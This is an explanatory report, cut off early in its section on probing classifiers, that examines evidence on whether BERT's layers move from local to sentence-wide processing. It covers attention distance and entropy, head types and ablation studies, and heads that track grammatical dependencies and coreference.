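# Do BERT's layers move from local to sentence-wide processing? Evidence from attention and attribution studies

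## What the claim says and how BERT passes information between words

BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is a neural network that turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model, developed at Google, as a base that others could adapt to tasks such as question answering with few added components. It is an encoder, a transformer in which every token can draw on the tokens before and after it. The text passes through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. The smaller model, BERT-base, has 12 layers, and BERT-large has 24. A small research field has studied what each layer contributes, and *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of the model.

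One popular answer sorts the layers by distance. Shallow layers handle relations between neighbouring words, middle layers handle longer syntactic and semantic links, and deep layers bring the whole sentence together. A made-up sentence shows what that would mean:

*The film that the critics praised last spring puts most viewers to sleep.*

"The" goes with "film", one position away. "Film" is also the subject of "puts", seven positions later, and the verb is singular to agree with "film" even though the plural "critics" is closer. Whether the sentence is favorable to the film depends on more than any pair of words, because "praised" is favorable and "puts most viewers to sleep" is not. On the three-stage account, BERT would connect "the" with "film" in the first few layers, connect "film" with "puts" in the middle layers, and determine whether the sentence is favorable near the top.

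Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) describe the three stages in nearly these words in *LIG* and add that they did not quantify them. Other recent papers make a similar-sounding claim, but about the type of information, not distance. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) assigns surface features such as part of speech to layers 1 to 5, syntactic and local semantic relations to layers 6 to 9, and abstract semantic features to layers 10 to 12. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) also describes a progression from surface patterns to higher-level concepts, but it places syntactic trees and dependencies in the earlier layers, whereas *Towards Explainability* places subject-verb agreement in the middle layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) gives part-of-speech tags as its example of "local information", so "local"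 there describes a property of one word, not a short distance between two.

### Inside one layer

Before the first layer, BERT splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. It puts a special token, [CLS], at the front and another, [SEP], at the end of each text segment. Each token then gets a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its segment and one for its position. The position vector matters for any question about distance because attention alone takes no account of word order. As Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues explained when they introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), order has to enter through the input.

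A layer starts from these vectors, or from the hidden states (the vectors at each position) that the layer below has produced. Each of its 12 attention heads applies three learned linear maps to the hidden state $z_i$ at position $i$ and gets a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, of 64 numbers each. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$, turns the comparisons into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and uses the weights to average the values:

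$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad u_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The weights from each position add up to 1. If a head at "film" gives 0.9 to "the" and 0.1 to "film" itself, its output $u_i$ is 0.9 times the value vector of "the" plus 0.1 times the value vector of "film". The division by $\sqrt{64}$ is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push the weights into a region where the gradients nearly vanish.

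The layer then strings the 12 head outputs together, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the hidden state it started from. This addition is the residual connection. Layer normalisation, which brings the numbers in each vector back to a standard scale, follows, and then a feed-forward network with a residual connection and a normalisation of its own. The equations that Suzuki and colleagues give for these two steps shorten to the following, with $a_i$ for the combined output of the 12 heads at position $i$ and $f$ for the feed-forward network:

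$$o_i = \mathrm{LN}(z_i + a_i)$$

$$z_i^{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}(o_i + f(o_i))$$

LN is layer normalisation. The feed-forward network widens each vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function and narrows it back to 768. It processes each position separately, so information passes between words only through attention. The residual connection adds each word's old vector to the output of attention.

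Apart from the position vectors in the input, nothing in this computation depends on the distance between words. "Film" can attend to "sleep" in layer 1 just as it can to "the". Vaswani and colleagues considered this ability to connect any two positions in a single layer an advantage of attention. If BERT's shallow layers are local, they became local through training.

That training had two parts. For the masked-word task Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the model predict them from their surroundings. A mask token replaced 80% of the picked tokens and a random token replaced 10%, while the last 10% stayed as they were. Since the model has no way of knowing which tokens it will have to predict or which are false, it must keep a context-dependent vector for all of them. When the mask falls on "puts", it needs "film" to get the singular. For next-sentence prediction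 the input held two stretches of text, the second of which really followed the first in half the cases, and the model had to decide which case it was from the final hidden state at [CLS]. (A "sentence" in this task is any stretch of running text, typically much longer than a grammatical sentence, so the whole input may be a good deal more than the whole sentence.)

Neither task rewards a layer for handling links between nearby words first. The two tasks also place different demands on the final layers. At the [CLS] position it is useful to combine information from the entire input, but at the positions chosen for prediction the last layer has to predict a particular word. Rogers and colleagues describe the final layers as the most task-specific. Before fine-tuning, that means specific to predicting masked words, which is not obviously the same as integrating information across a sentence.

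This report numbers the layers of BERT-base from 1, next to the input, to 12 at the top. BERT-large has 24 layers, so its layer 12 is only halfway up. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, also count from 1, and their "head 8-10" is head 10 of layer 8. Some papers start from 0, but they differ in what layer 0 is. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, use layer 0 for the input vectors before any attention, so their layer 1 is the same as layer 1 here. Suzuki and colleagues number the panels of their main figure from 0 to 11, so their Layer 0 is layer 1 here and their Layer 4 is layer 5.

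### Why a deep hidden state is a mixture

After one layer, the vector at "film" also contains information that attention has brought in from other words. The next layer applies attention to these mixed vectors and mixes them again.

Suppose "that" attends to the adjacent word "film" in layer 1, "praised" attends to "that" in layer 2, and "puts" attends to "praised" in layer 3, with the last two steps each reaching three positions back. Some information from "film" has then moved seven positions to "puts", although no single step was longer than three. The attention map of layer 3 (the table of all of a head's weights) would show a link from "puts" to "praised" but none to "film". A long step can also carry information from nearby words. If "film" has already absorbed some information from "most viewers", then when "puts" attends to "film", some of what it receives comes from words right beside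 it.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, raised this point against many earlier studies, including that of Clark and colleagues. Attention connects hidden states, which they call "mixtures of multiple words", so drawing lines between words assumes that each hidden state still represents its own word. They tested that assumption and found that a simple learned mapping could usually recover the original word from its hidden state, even in the deep layers. The word labels on an attention map therefore have some meaning, but they leave out whatever else the hidden states contain.

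### Three claims in one

Once hidden states are mixtures, "from local to sentence-wide" comes apart into three statements:

- **Per-layer reach grows with depth.** A single deep layer moves information between positions that lie further apart than those a single shallow layer connects.
- **Cumulative reach grows with depth.** The input words that influence a deep hidden state lie further from its position than the words that influence a shallow one.
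- **The kind of relation changes with depth.** Shallow layers deal with, say, determiners and parts of speech, and deeper layers with subjects, semantic roles or the sense of the whole.

Cumulative reach can grow even if all 12 layers have the same narrow reach, because each layer passes on information that earlier layers have already moved. Reach per layer can also grow while cumulative reach stays the same. If layer 1 spread every word evenly over the sentence, each hidden state would draw on all 13 words from then on, and later layers could reach further without extending cumulative reach. This supposition has some basis, because Clark and colleagues found some of the most broadly attending heads in the first layer.

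The kind of relation is a separate matter from both. In the example sentence, "critics" is the subject of the neighbouring verb "praised", while "film" is the subject of "puts", seven positions away. A network could resolve both links in the same middle layer because both are subjects, or it could resolve the short one early and the long one late. Only the second pattern depends on distance. In ordinary text, kind and distance are hard to separate because some kinds of relation are usually shorter than others. A determiner usually stands close to its noun, while coreference links, which join two mentions of the same thing, are usually longer than syntactic ones, as Clark and colleagues point out. If coreference appears in deeper layers than determiner links do, that fits growing distance, greater difficulty and a change of kind about equally well. Comparing short and long instances of the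 same relation would better distinguish these explanations.

Part-of-speech tags, the standard example of information found in shallow layers, are weak evidence about whether those layers work on neighbouring words. The part of speech of most words is clear without their neighbours. Tenney and colleagues report that 89% of the tags are already correct at layer 0, before any attention has taken place.

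"Sentence-wide" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that deep heads attend broadly, that many input words influence a deep hidden state, or that the top layers contain some fact about the sentence as a whole, such as the verdict on the film. The last does not follow from the others, because the top layers could mix together all the words of the review without containing the verdict in a usable form. Devlin and colleagues warn that the final [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence until the model is trained further on a task.

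### What each measurement picks up

Nobody can check these statements against a known answer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes its own measure but acknowledges that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model. Researchers have relied mostly on attention maps, attribution and probing classifiers, which measure different things.

BERT-base produces 144 attention maps for every input, one for each head in each layer. They are the most direct evidence of each layer's reach, since they show how far from each position the weight goes. But the weights are shares and don't measure how much information a head moves. A head may give half its weight to a position whose value vector is close to zero, and then it moves almost nothing from there. The maps also leave out the residual connection and the feed-forward network. Clark and colleagues argue that an attention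 weight has a clear meaning, which is how much a word counts in computing the next vector. Rogers and colleagues report that others dispute this, and add that in a model with many layers the patterns of individual heads can give only a partial account.

Attribution measures influence instead. The gradient version that Brunner and colleagues use calculates how strongly a given hidden state would respond to a slight change in each input word's vector, then gives each word a share of the total. The calculation covers everything between the input and that hidden state, including values, residual connections and feed-forward networks, so it is suited to measuring cumulative reach. The same method can measure per-layer reach by starting from the hidden states just below a layer instead of from the input. The scores measure how strong an influence is, but not the reason for it. A strong influence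 of "film" on "puts" might reflect grammatical number, or that films are more likely than critics to put people to sleep. A gradient also describes only small changes around the actual input.

A cruder way to measure influence is to disturb the text and see which layers change. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) did this by shuffling blocks of several words within sentences. Larger blocks preserve more short-range order, and compared with smaller blocks they distorted only the deeper layers. This supports growing cumulative reach without relying on attention weights or gradients, but it cannot show whether individual layers also reach further.

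Probing classifiers test what kinds of relation BERT's hidden states encode. The researcher freezes BERT and trains a small model to predict a label from its hidden states, for instance that "film" is the subject of "puts". Tenney and colleagues gave their classifier only the vectors at the words in question, so any information it had about the rest of the sentence must have come through BERT's layers. A high score means that the information can be extracted from a layer, but not how it got there. The layer may have drawn it from "film" seven positions away or inherited it from the layer below. A high score also doesn't show how BERT uses the information, if it does. As Tenney and colleagues write, "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. Rogers and colleagues note that the more powerful the classifier, the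 less certain it is that a good score reflects BERT rather than the classifier itself.

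## How far attention reaches in each layer

Of the three statements, the one about per-layer reach is the easiest to test, because attention maps show it directly. Attention distance is the average gap between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. For one head and an input of $n$ tokens it is

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\,|i-j|}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}}$$

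The denominator is $n$ unless the researcher leaves out some weights, such as those on the special tokens. To plot $D$ against depth, researchers average it over many texts and over the heads in each layer.

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight from position $i$, whatever the distance:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Attention entropy, measured in nats, is 0 when all the weight goes to one token and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ tokens get the same share. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same spread, which is easier to picture. A head that puts all its weight on a single token 100 positions away has a very large distance but an entropy of zero.

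Suppose that a head gives 0.7 of its weight to the next token, 0.2 to a token two positions away and 0.1 to a token 20 positions away. Its distance is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3.1$$

although 90% of the weight lies within two positions. The one distant token supplies 2.0 of the 3.1. If it stood three positions away instead of 20, the distance would drop to 1.4, while the entropy would stay at 0.80 nats, the equivalent of about 2.2 equally weighted tokens.

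Uniform attention causes a bigger problem. When a head gives every token in a sequence of $n$ tokens the same weight, $D$ is the average gap between two positions picked at random, which is $(n^2-1)/(3n)$, or about $n/3$. For 128 tokens, this is about 43 positions. Such a head doesn't link any particular words, yet it counts as much longer-range than a head that reliably connects "film" with "puts" seven positions later.

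Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models* that a head with random initial weights spreads its attention roughly evenly across the input. Before training, BERT's mean attention distance should therefore be about $n/3$ in every layer for an input of $n$ tokens. After training, a large distance in some layer can mean either that the layer has learned to link distant tokens or that its attention never narrowed. The entropy of the attention weights helps to distinguish these two cases.

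### Local and broad heads in BERT-base

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each consisting of two consecutive paragraphs and up to 128 tokens long. They measured how much attention each head gives to the current, previous and next tokens, rather than a mean distance.

Most heads put little attention on the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average. Five others, in layers 1, 2 (two heads), 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token. Six of these nine heads are in the first four layers, and none is above layer 8. The most strictly local heads therefore cluster towards the input, which fits the three-stage account, but they make up only about 6% of all heads.

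The lower layers also contain the broadest heads. Some of these, particularly in layer 1, spread their attention so widely that no single word typically gets more than 10% of it. Clark and colleagues describe the output of such a head as roughly a bag of vectors, a blend of the whole text with little trace of which word contributed what. Because layer 1 has both these broad heads and a head that attends to the next token, a mean distance for the layer would not describe either kind.

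In most layers, the entropy of attention from [CLS] is close to the average over all positions, but in layer 12, the last layer, it is unusually high, at 3.89 nats out of a maximum of 4.85 for a 128-token segment. This is equivalent to attending equally to about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues connect this broad attention with next-sentence prediction. It is good evidence that BERT gathers information from the whole input in its last layer, but only at [CLS].

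Special tokens make distances in the upper half of BERT hard to interpret. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention goes to [SEP], whereas a token that occurs twice among 128 would get about 1/64 under uniform attention. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function doesn't apply. This attention can dominate the mean distance. If a head at position 28 gives half its weight to the [SEP] at position 128, that adds 50 positions to its mean distance, more than the total under uniform attention. From position 120, the same behaviour adds only 4. The added distance depends on where the segment ends, not on any relation between words.

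### Curves by depth

Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Scale Self-Attention for Text Classification*, measured attention distances in BERT to guide the design of smaller transformers. They ran BERT on CoNLL03, a dataset for recognising names in text, treated the largest weight in an attention map as a link, and recorded its length. Short links dominated in the shallow layers. The share of longer links grew slowly with depth, but local links still made up a large share in the final layer.

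This is the most direct support for growing per-layer reach in BERT, but its strength is hard to judge. Guo and colleagues plot the shift but don't give a number for each layer. Taking only the strongest link also ignores how widely a head spreads its attention. When a head attends almost uniformly, tiny differences in weight decide which link is strongest, so the length of that link means little. Guo and colleagues also do not mention removing [CLS] and [SEP]. Because so much attention goes to [SEP] from layer 6 upwards, links to [SEP] may account for part of the shift towards long links.

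Their plot of individual heads matches what Clark and colleagues saw in layer 1. One first-layer head attended only over short distances, while another attended about equally across all distances.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a local-first arrangement is useful. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and limited each head to a window of a given width. Accuracy was slightly higher with more narrow heads in the shallow layers (85.9%) than with the same mix of widths in every layer (84.9%) or with the most wide heads in the shallow layers (84.3%). In a separate artificial task that required matching numbers from opposite ends of a sequence, models with only narrow heads did poorly, even with six layers, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the lower layers need some wide heads as well.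 They recommended an even mix of widths for the top layer because they interpreted BERT's own final layer that way, so their overall design does not quite progress from local to global.

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, which tested a 12-layer BERT on inputs of 128 tokens. In the initial layers, attention was spread over the whole attention map. In the middle layers it concentrated near the diagonal, where each token attends to itself and its neighbours, and in the last layers it fell mostly on periods and commas. They show maps for one text but report a similar trend for every input.

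For each head, they also took the dot product of the output vectors at every pair of positions and looked at how far apart the most similar pairs were. They plot layers 2, 7 and 12 (numbered 1, 6 and 11 in the paper). The distances were close to random in layer 2, extremely short in layer 7, and slightly longer but still short in layer 12.

Similarity of outputs measures reach only indirectly, since two positions can get similar outputs because both drew on the same token, such as a comma. In the final layer, every head but one had an average distance below 50 positions, but this is weaker evidence of short reach than it seems, because random pairs among 128 tokens are about 43 positions apart on average. The dip in the middle layers is more useful, and it also appears in the attention maps.

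### The same measurement on GPT-2

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) computed the attention distance defined above for every head of GPT-2 small. This model also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but it is a decoder, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. It is trained to predict the next token. They used 10,000 sentences from a Wikipedia corpus whose sentences average 27.7 tokens. They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of all attention on average and over 97% in some heads. They took this token to be the default target of attention when the sentence contains nothing relevant to a head.

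Vig and Belinkov found that attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers, which they present as confirmation that these layers capture longer-distance relationships. However, distance did not increase steadily with depth, as it was greater in layers 1 and 2 than in layers 3 to 5. (Vig and Belinkov count from 0, so these are layers 0 and 1 and layers 2 to 4 in their paper.) They suggest that the many high-entropy heads in the first two layers are responsible, and distance and entropy had a correlation of 0.61 across all heads.

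Heads differed widely even within a layer. The standard deviation across heads was 3.6 positions, close to the length of a typical grammatical link in the corpus. The head with the greatest mean distance, 14.2 positions, is in layer 6, in the middle of the model, and has one of the lowest entropies. It connects words in repeated phrases, which often stand far apart, and the mean for layer 6 does not show this long-range link.

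Vig and Belinkov then measured what share of each head's attention joins two words in a dependency relation, a labelled grammatical link such as the one between a verb and its object. This share had a correlation of −0.73 with attention distance and was highest in layers 3 to 5, where attention spanned the shortest distance. In GPT-2, then, syntax is associated with shorter links, whereas the three-stage account associates it with longer ones.

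Much of that correlation arises because grammatically related words in English tend to be close together, though. Dependency relations in the corpus spanned 3.89 tokens on average. Two adjacent tokens had a 42% chance of being in such a relation, compared with 7% at a distance of five and 2% at a distance of ten. The head with the highest alignment, also 42%, attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. It scores well because adjacent tokens are so often grammatically linked, so its score is not evidence that it processes grammar.

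Several of these results may not hold for an encoder. A BERT token can attend in both directions, so uniform attention gives a distance of about $n/3$, compared with about $n/4$ in a decoder. GPT-2's default attention goes to the start of the sentence, while BERT's goes largely to [SEP], in the middle and at the end of the input, so leaving out the first token would not remove the effect of default attention from BERT's curve. The long links in GPT-2's deep layers also look closely tied to its training. For example, one deep head connects the end of a noun phrase with its main noun, which helps to predict the verb that comes next. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, so that link is less useful to it. Vig and Belinkov named BERT as a subject for future work because of its two-way attention and its sentence-level training task. The warning about broad heads also applies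 to BERT, since the formula would count the broad heads in its first layer as long-range.

### Head types differ in number and in depth

If single layers contain such different heads, it makes sense to sort the heads first and then ask where each type is found. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted the attention maps of BERT-base into five patterns:

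- **Vertical:** nearly all positions attend to the same few tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP], which draws vertical stripes on the map.
- **Diagonal:** each position attends to the previous or the next token.
- **Vertical and diagonal:** a mix of the two.
- **Block:** when the input has two sentences, tokens attend within their own sentence.
- **Heterogeneous:** the pattern varies with the input and has no fixed structure.

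Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an image classifier to recognise five patterns, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86. They then applied it to versions of BERT further trained on various language tasks. The share of maps classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on a paraphrase task to 61% on pairs of questions from Quora. They treat these shares as an upper limit on the proportion of heads that could capture linguistic structure beyond adjacency and separators. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reports the same five patterns.

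The percentages are broken down by task, not by layer, so they provide little evidence about how attention changes with depth. Kovaleva and colleagues do report that earlier layers attend to [CLS] and later layers to [SEP]. [CLS] is always the first token, so attention to it also adds distances that don't reflect relations between words.

Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, sorted the heads by distance without hand labels. They used BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, after further training on SQuAD, a task in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They described each of the 384 heads by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 inputs. One is a token's attention to itself, and four are its attention to [CLS], [SEP], commas and periods. The other 16 record its attention to the remaining tokens by distance, in steps of one sixteenth of the input length.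 These steps are coarse, since in an input of 320 tokens the first step covers every token within 20 positions.

A standard clustering algorithm then grouped the heads into four types. Dense heads attend widely and give little attention to special tokens, diagonal heads attend mostly at short range, and vertical heads attend mostly to special tokens. The fourth type, dense and vertical heads, combines long-range attention with attention to special tokens. To see which types matter, Guan and colleagues set the attention of one type at a time to zero, or replaced it with uniform attention, and tested the model without retraining it. The intact model had an accuracy of 82.85.

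| Head type | Share of heads | Typical depth | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.04% | first layers | 79.92 | 74.68 |
| Diagonal | 25.56% | almost all layers | 4.59 | 1.27 |
| Dense and vertical | 34.11% | middle layers | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Vertical | 13.28% | upper layers | 81.42 | 53.17 |

The printed shares add up to only 98.99%. The figure for diagonal heads is probably a misprint for 26.56%, which would be exactly 102 heads and would bring the total to about 100%.

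The depths at which each type of head usually occurs don't fit the idea that attention widens steadily from layer to layer. Dense heads, which have the most long-range attention, are found mainly in the first layers. Vertical heads in the upper layers mostly attend to special tokens, and diagonal heads occur at almost every depth.

The types also differ greatly in importance. Removing the diagonal heads cut accuracy from 82.85 to 4.59, while removing about as many dense heads lowered it by only three points. Giving the dense heads uniform attention caused a modest loss, which Guan and colleagues take as a sign that the heads' exact weights hardly matter. But uniform attention is itself disruptive. It did more damage than removal for every type, most likely because it makes each head add an average of the whole input at every position.

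Guan and colleagues also removed only the within-sentence or only the between-sentence attention from heads of a given type. When the diagonal heads lost their within-sentence attention, accuracy fell to 16.96 according to the table, or 19.96 according to the text. Removing their between-sentence attention barely changed accuracy (82.29). For the dense and vertical heads, accuracy was lower without between-sentence attention (77.95) than without within-sentence attention (80.28). When only these heads could attend to other sentences, accuracy was still 75.54.

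BERT-large therefore uses largely different heads for short and long distances, and both kinds can occur in the same layer. The experiment removed the diagonal heads from all layers at once, so it can't show whether local heads matter as much in deep layers as in shallow ones.

Heads can also have several roles at once. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, tested this in BERT-base after fine-tuning on four tasks. For each role, they compared the average attention weight on its target tokens, such as those within two positions, with the average weight on all tokens. They assigned a head a role only if this ratio was significantly above 3 over 1,000 inputs. They added the significance test because a few unusual inputs can inflate an average, which can also happen with mean attention distances.

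In all three tasks with two-part inputs, heads that attend throughout the current sentence were already common in layer 1. In the last three layers, heads often had no role other than attending to [CLS] or [SEP]. On average, 70.9% of the heads that follow grammatical links also counted as local, so it is hard to argue that such heads capture long-range syntax. In the last four layers, fine-tuning shifted attention somewhat from special tokens to tokens in the same sentence, so some sentence-wide attention there may come from the task rather than pre-training.

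Using the same ratio, Pande and colleagues found in 2020 that local heads occur throughout BERT-base, with fewer in the later layers. They also measured how strongly each layer's attention output responds to small changes in its inputs. In every layer, it responded more to tokens within two positions than to grammatically related tokens further away, although the nearby tokens included the token itself.

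They then trained versions of BERT whose heads could attend to at most two positions on either side. These models lost only 2 to 3% on four language tasks. Twelve such layers can still carry information across 24 positions, so a model can do well on these tasks without its later layers attending farther than its earlier ones.

On this evidence, BERT's attention distance does not rise steadily with depth. Strictly local heads become less common in the higher layers, and the strongest attention links probably get longer. But the first layer already attends very broadly, and a simple mean of attention distance would most likely start high, fall and then rise again. The size of that rise depends on how one treats attention to [SEP]. None of these studies reports BERT-base's mean distance for each layer with the special tokens excluded, which would show the actual pattern.

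### Encoders with built-in local and global layers

In some newer encoders, the designers decide before training which layers are limited to local attention. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these, ModernBERT, as a successor to BERT. It has 22 layers in its base version and 28 in its large one. In every third layer, each token can attend to the whole input. In the others, it can attend only within a sliding window of 128 tokens, 64 on either side. This saves computation on long inputs. At ModernBERT's maximum of 8,192 tokens, a global head computes about 67 million attention weights and a local head about one million.

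The global layers are spread through the whole stack. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) specifies them for ModernBERT-large counting from 0; counting from 1, they are layers 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28. The first layer can attend to the entire text, but the next two cannot. With uniform attention over 8,192 tokens, the average attention distance would be about 2,700 positions in a global layer and about 32 in a local one, so a plot of distance by layer would rise and fall repeatedly. Warner and colleagues reported that ModernBERT achieved state-of-the-art results for encoders at the time, which suggests that an encoder can work well without putting its local layers first.

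Later models also alternate local and global attention, including the French models in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) and the Turkish encoder *TabiBERT* (2025), which has the same 128-token window and a global layer every third layer.

A window sets only an upper limit on reach, and it hardly restricts attention in short texts. The inputs in *Deneb-Vritra* average 101 tokens, so a token in a local layer can already attend to most of a typical input. In a text of 65 tokens or fewer, no two tokens are more than 64 positions apart, so the window excludes nothing. Every layer of ModernBERT is therefore in effect global for a single sentence such as the one about the film, and researchers would have to measure how far its heads actually reach, as they do for BERT.

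## Where grammatical and semantic links appear across the layers

In the three-stage account, BERT's middle layers handle the longer syntactic and semantic links, a claim about both the type of link and its length. Attention distance can't test the claim about type, because it doesn't measure which words a head connects, and in GPT-2 the layers whose attention best matched grammar had the shortest distances. A more direct test is to take sentences whose grammatical links linguists have already marked and find which layers recover those links.

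### Heads that follow one grammatical relation

Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a ready-made classifier. For each word, the head's prediction is the other word to which it gives the most attention, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP]. If a head at "critics" gives its largest weight to "praised", it predicts a link between the two. They checked these predictions against the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, which is text annotated with its grammatical structure. For each relation they tried both directions, from the dependent to the word it depends on and the reverse. BERT splits about 8% of the words in this data into several tokens, so they added up the attention that a word's pieces received and averaged the attention that the pieces gave.

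A head that relies only on word order, like the GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token, can still score well on this test. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at a set distance and direction from the dependent. They used the best-scoring offset for each relation. For determiners, the best offset is the next word, which is correct 51.7% of the time and wrong whenever another word separates the determiner from its noun, as in "the long film".

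| Relation | Example | Best head | Layer | Accuracy | Baseline | Best offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | **the** film | 8-11 | 8 | 94.3% | 51.7% | next word |
| Direct object | watch the **film** | 8-10 | 8 | 86.8% | 40.0% | two words back |
| Object of a preposition | in the **cinema** | 9-6 | 9 | 76.3% | 34.6% | two words back |
| Noun compound | **film** critic | 4-10 | 4 | 70.4% | 70.2% | next word |

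The first three heads are far more accurate than any fixed offset, and they are all in layers 8 and 9. The head for noun compounds, in layer 4, does no better than always choosing the next word. BERT has next-word heads in several other layers too, so this head's position is weak evidence of where the model handles compounds. The best head for subjects (the relation between "film" and "puts") is again in layer 8, but it is only modestly more accurate than the best fixed offset (58.5% against 45.5%).

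The 14 relations that Clark and colleagues list give weak support to the idea that longer links belong to deeper layers. For ten relations, the best offset is an adjacent word, and the best heads are spread over layers 4 to 8. For the other four, it is two words away, and the best heads are all in layers 8 and 9. But head 4-10 is the best head for four of the ten short relations, and determiners, whose links are about as short as possible, have their best head in layer 8, the same layer as direct objects. The difference between one word and two is also tiny compared with the distances in the three-stage account.

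No single head captures grammar as a whole. The usual measure is the unlabelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which a method finds the word they depend on, whatever the relation. The best head, 7-6, scores 34.5, compared with 26.3 for always choosing the next word.

Combining heads works much better. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that weights the attention of all 144 heads according to the two words in question, and it scored 77. Some of that score comes from GloVe vectors, ready-made word vectors from another model, which the classifier uses to represent the two words. With the attention weights alone it scored 61, and a network that had only the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words scored 58. When Clark and colleagues replaced BERT's trained attention with that of a mostly random network, the full classifier's score fell to 30. BERT's attention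 therefore contains a good deal of grammatical information, but the classifier pools all the layers, so it can't show which ones contain it.

### A coreference head below the grammar heads

Coreference links are usually longer than grammatical ones, but the best head for coreference is in layer 5, below the best heads for objects and determiners, so the length of a link does not determine its depth.

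Clark and colleagues tested coreference on documents cut to 128 tokens. They counted a head as correct when the main word of a mention attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing. Head 5-4 was correct 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other mention was correct 27% of the time, choosing the nearest mention with the same main word 52%, and using a simple system of hand-written rules 69%.

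Coreference may appear in an early layer because many coreferent mentions share a word or have similar meanings, so a head can match them without first parsing the sentence. Clark and colleagues suggest that head 5-4 matches synonyms, since it does particularly well on mentions with a common noun (58%, against 40% for matching identical words). It also finds the right antecedent for 64% of pronouns, only six points below the hand-written rules. For coreference, at least, the type of link explains the layer better than its length does.

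### Picking the best of many heads

These results come from searching for the best head for each relation. With 144 heads and two directions, each relation has 288 candidates, so the highest score will somewhat overstate that head's accuracy. The best head's layer is even less certain than its accuracy, because the runner-up could be almost as accurate and be four layers away. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer tend to distribute their attention in similar ways, which makes the best head's layer a little less accidental. But this similarity is limited, since heads 8-10 and 8-11, both in layer 8, specialise in different relations.

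Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran almost the same test on BERT-large and added a control, a BERT-large with random weights. Both models have 384 heads, but the best random heads found only 12.9% of direct objects and 16.8% of subjects, compared with 86.4% and 60.7% for the best trained heads. Luck in choosing the best of 384 heads can't explain differences that large. However, random heads spread their attention almost evenly, so they probably vary less than trained ones, and the control may understate how much choosing the best head inflates a score. The fixed-offset baseline came closer to the trained model. It reached about 40% on both direct objects and subjects, but on adjectives it scored 78.7% against 84.0% for the best head, and on adverbs 57.6% against 62.6%.

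Htut and colleagues also looked for a head that captures a whole sentence's grammar. They treated each attention map as a network of weighted connections and extracted the tree with the highest total weight, even supplying the correct root word. The best trees were only slightly better than a baseline that links each word to the next. Like Clark and colleagues, they found heads that track single relations but none that parses sentences in general. Their table gives the best accuracy for each relation but not the layer of the head that achieved it, so it confirms that some heads follow grammar but not that these heads are in the middle layers.

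After further training on MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for two relations that tend to be long. It went from 26.6% to 34.5% for adverbial clauses and from 48.1% to 63.0% for subjects that are themselves clauses. It fell slightly for most shorter relations. Htut and colleagues conclude that a semantic task encourages long-distance links. However, clausal subjects are rare. All the percentages reported for them are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test data may have contained as few as 27 cases and that the 15-point gain may come from four of them.

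### What probing classifiers find in each layer

Attention heads show where BERT connects words, but the result of a connection may stay in the hidden states for many later layers. Probing classifiers therefore provide a separate check on which layers contain grammatical information.

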